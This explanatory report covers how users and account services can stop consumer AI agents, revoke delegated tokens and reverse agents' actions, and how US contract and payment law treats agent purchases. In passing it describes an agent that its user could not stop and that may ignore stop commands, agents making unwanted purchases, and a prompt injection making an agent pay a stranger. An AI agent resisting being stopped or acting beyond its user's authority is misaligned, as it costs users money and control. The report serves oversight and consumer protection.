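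Automatic renewal can also undo a repair. CMS says many of its 2025 cancellations involved coverage that it had already identified as fraudulent but that then renewed for another year. A thorough repair therefore has to stop anything the delegate set up to happen later.

### Stopping one person's AI agent

A user can usually pause an AI agent in the vendor's app, but Summer Yue could not stop hers from her phone. Canceling the agent's access through the account service is more reliable because it works even if the agent ignores a command to stop. The steps for canceling access depend on how the agent gained it.

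| How the AI agent got in | How to stop it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Shared password | Change the password and sign out every device | Other apps the AI agent connected to the account |
| Logged-in browser | End the session in the account's security settings | New logins, if the AI agent can still use a saved password |
| Access token | Cancel the connection at the account service | Tokens held by sub-agents and connectors |
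| Open mandate for a purchase | Cancel the mandate | Orders the merchant has already accepted |

The Internet Engineering Task Force's 2013 standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* describes how software can ask an authorization server to cancel a token. Software often holds a long-lived "refresh token" that it uses to get new access tokens. When the server cancels a refresh token, it should also cancel the access tokens from the same approval, if it can. But some account services check only an access token's signature and expiry time, without asking the server, so they accept a canceled token until it expires.

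Delegation makes the delay longer. In the earlier example, a user's AI agent held token A and gave a sub-agent token B, which lasted ten minutes. A connector exchanged token B for token C, which lasted two minutes and opened her email. Suppose the server does not link these tokens:

1. At 1:59 p.m., the sub-agent receives a new token B, valid until 2:09.
2. At 2:00, the user cancels token A.
3. Just before 2:09, the connector exchanges token B for a new token C.
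4. Token C expires just before 2:11.

The connector could therefore read her receipts for almost 11 minutes after she thought she had stopped everything. If the tokens lasted a day each, her receipts would be exposed for up to two days. The server can prevent this by recording which approval each token came from and canceling all the tokens from the same approval together. That is harder when several companies issue the tokens. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework gives companies a standard way to tell one another that access has ended, but only companies that adopt it receive the message.

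None of this helps if the connector got its own access through a separate login. The user would have to find that connection and cancel it too, so an account service should show her every company that can access her account, including any her AI agent connected.

### Stopping a whole vendor

An account service can also block all of a vendor's AI agents at once, as Amazon did with Muse. This is the right response if a faulty update is making thousands of wrong payments, but it also interrupts every user whose agent was working properly. If a marketplace blocked a vendor on December 15, people relying on that vendor's agents could miss the deadline for January coverage.

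The account service can often take narrower measures, such as blocking payments but allowing reading, or blocking a single software version. It can also refuse new connections while existing ones continue, but this has the same weakness as CMS's freeze on new brokers, because the AI agents already causing trouble keep their access.

Automatic detection will stop some AI agents by mistake. If a bank monitors a million agents and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of them each day, it will interrupt 1,000 honest users a day. Briefly pausing an agent and asking the user to confirm what she wanted would do little harm in most of these cases. A week-long suspension with no explanation would repeat what happened to some brokers in 2024.

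Unlike a suspended broker, who can't prove that he will behave honestly in the future, a vendor can rerun the task that went wrong and show that a corrected version handles it properly. The account service could then restore access gradually, starting with a few users.

### Reversing what an AI agent did

Stopping an AI agent doesn't undo its earlier actions, and some of them are permanent.

| Action | How to reverse it | What may remain |
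|---|---|---|
| Deleted email | Restore it from the trash | Anything already erased for good |
| Sent email | Send a correction | The recipient has read it |
| Purchase | Cancel or return it | Fees, and goods that can't be returned |
| Bank transfer | Ask the bank to recall it | Money the recipient has withdrawn |
| Change of health plan | Restore the old plan from the original date | Delayed treatment |
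| Disclosure of private data | Ask the recipient to delete it | Copies and knowledge |

The account service can reverse a change only if it kept a record of the earlier state, such as Elena's old phone number after an AI agent replaces it. One correction can also require others. Canceling her plan changes her tax credit, which changes her tax form, so a system that reverses only the first step leaves her with an incorrect tax bill.

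### Contracts made by AI agents

Under US law, a contract can generally still bind a user when her AI agent makes a purchase she didn't want. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, covers purchases by software. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action, which describes most consumer AI agents.

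Under Section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew about it or reviewed the terms. So a shop's website and a customer's AI agent can make a binding sale while the customer is asleep. The official comments to the act treat an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it. They also address the possibility that software could "act autonomously, and not just automatically," and leave courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent."

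Section 10 lets a person cancel a transaction if she made an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and the agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct it. She must promptly report the error, must not have benefited from what she received, and must take reasonable steps to return it. The parties can't remove this right by contract.

This works well for a shopper who types "72" instead of "12" on a website with no review page. It fits Matt Smith's order of 72 eggs poorly, because the section covers an error "made by the individual" and his AI agent made this one. A court might treat the agent's error as Smith's, but most shops show a review page before payment, where the agent could have corrected the order. If the section didn't apply, Smith would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which rarely helps a buyer unless the seller knew or should have known that something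 was wrong.

Another part of section 10 could become more useful. It applies when both sides have agreed to use a security procedure that detects errors, but only one side follows it. If the procedure would have caught a mistake, the side that followed it can cancel the transaction. Suppose a shop has agreed to check signed mandates under Google's AP2 protocol. Smith's mandate doesn't mention eggs, but the shop skips the check and sends them. Smith would have a good argument for canceling the order.

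### Unauthorized bank transfers

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, limits what consumers lose when someone takes money from their bank accounts. It defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone else starts without actual authority and that doesn't benefit the consumer. If a thief uses a stolen card or login, the consumer typically loses at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of discovering the theft, and at most $500 if she waits longer. She can lose more if she doesn't report unauthorized transfers within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing them.

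Under an exception to the rule, if a consumer gives someone the means to use her account, that person's transfers generally don't count as unauthorized until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. Under the official commentary, the exception covers a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority she gave, so she is fully liable for those transfers.

Regulation E does not mention AI agents, and its definition of "person" covers people and organizations but not software, so the likely results below are interpretations.

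| What happened | Likely result |
|---|---|
| A thief steals the user's login and sends himself money | Unauthorized, so the caps apply |
| Her AI agent misreads her request and pays too much | Probably authorized, so she bears the loss |
| A prompt injection makes her AI agent pay a stranger | Uncertain |
| Her AI agent makes a payment after she told the bank to stop accepting its transfers | Probably unauthorized |

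In the second case, how a court classifies the AI agent may not matter. If the agent is only a tool, the user started the transfer herself, and if the vendor counts as the other person, she gave the vendor access. The Ninth Circuit's description of Perplexity's Assistant as "a tool, not a person" fits the first reading, though the court was interpreting hacking laws.

The prompt injection case is harder. The user never gave the stranger access, and the commentary treats a transfer as unauthorized when someone obtains the consumer's login through fraud. The user could argue that the stranger started the transfer by deceiving her software. The bank could reply that the stranger never had her login, and that an AI agent she chose to trust made the payment.

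The law requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorized, but the bank could use a record of the user's own login and an approved connection as evidence. After she reports an error, the bank generally has ten business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it provisionally returns the money. Canceling the AI agent's token may not count as notifying the bank, so she should do both.

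For credit cards, federal law caps the cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50, but the cap doesn't apply if whoever used the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. A user who gives her AI agent the card probably gives it at least apparent authority. She may still be able to dispute a charge for goods that never arrived or that she refused to accept.

### Recovering the loss from the vendor

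A user who can't recover her money from the shop or bank can try to recover it from the company that runs the AI agent. Companies have had little success blaming their software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its website chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. But that passenger relied on a chatbot that acted for the airline, whereas a shopping agent acts for the user, so the shop may have a stronger claim than the user to have relied on it.

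Under a California law in force since January 2026, companies that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care, that something else caused the loss, or that the user was partly at fault. The user would also have to overcome any limits on liability in the vendor's terms of service. For a loss the size of Smith's egg order, bringing a claim would usually cost more than the refund.
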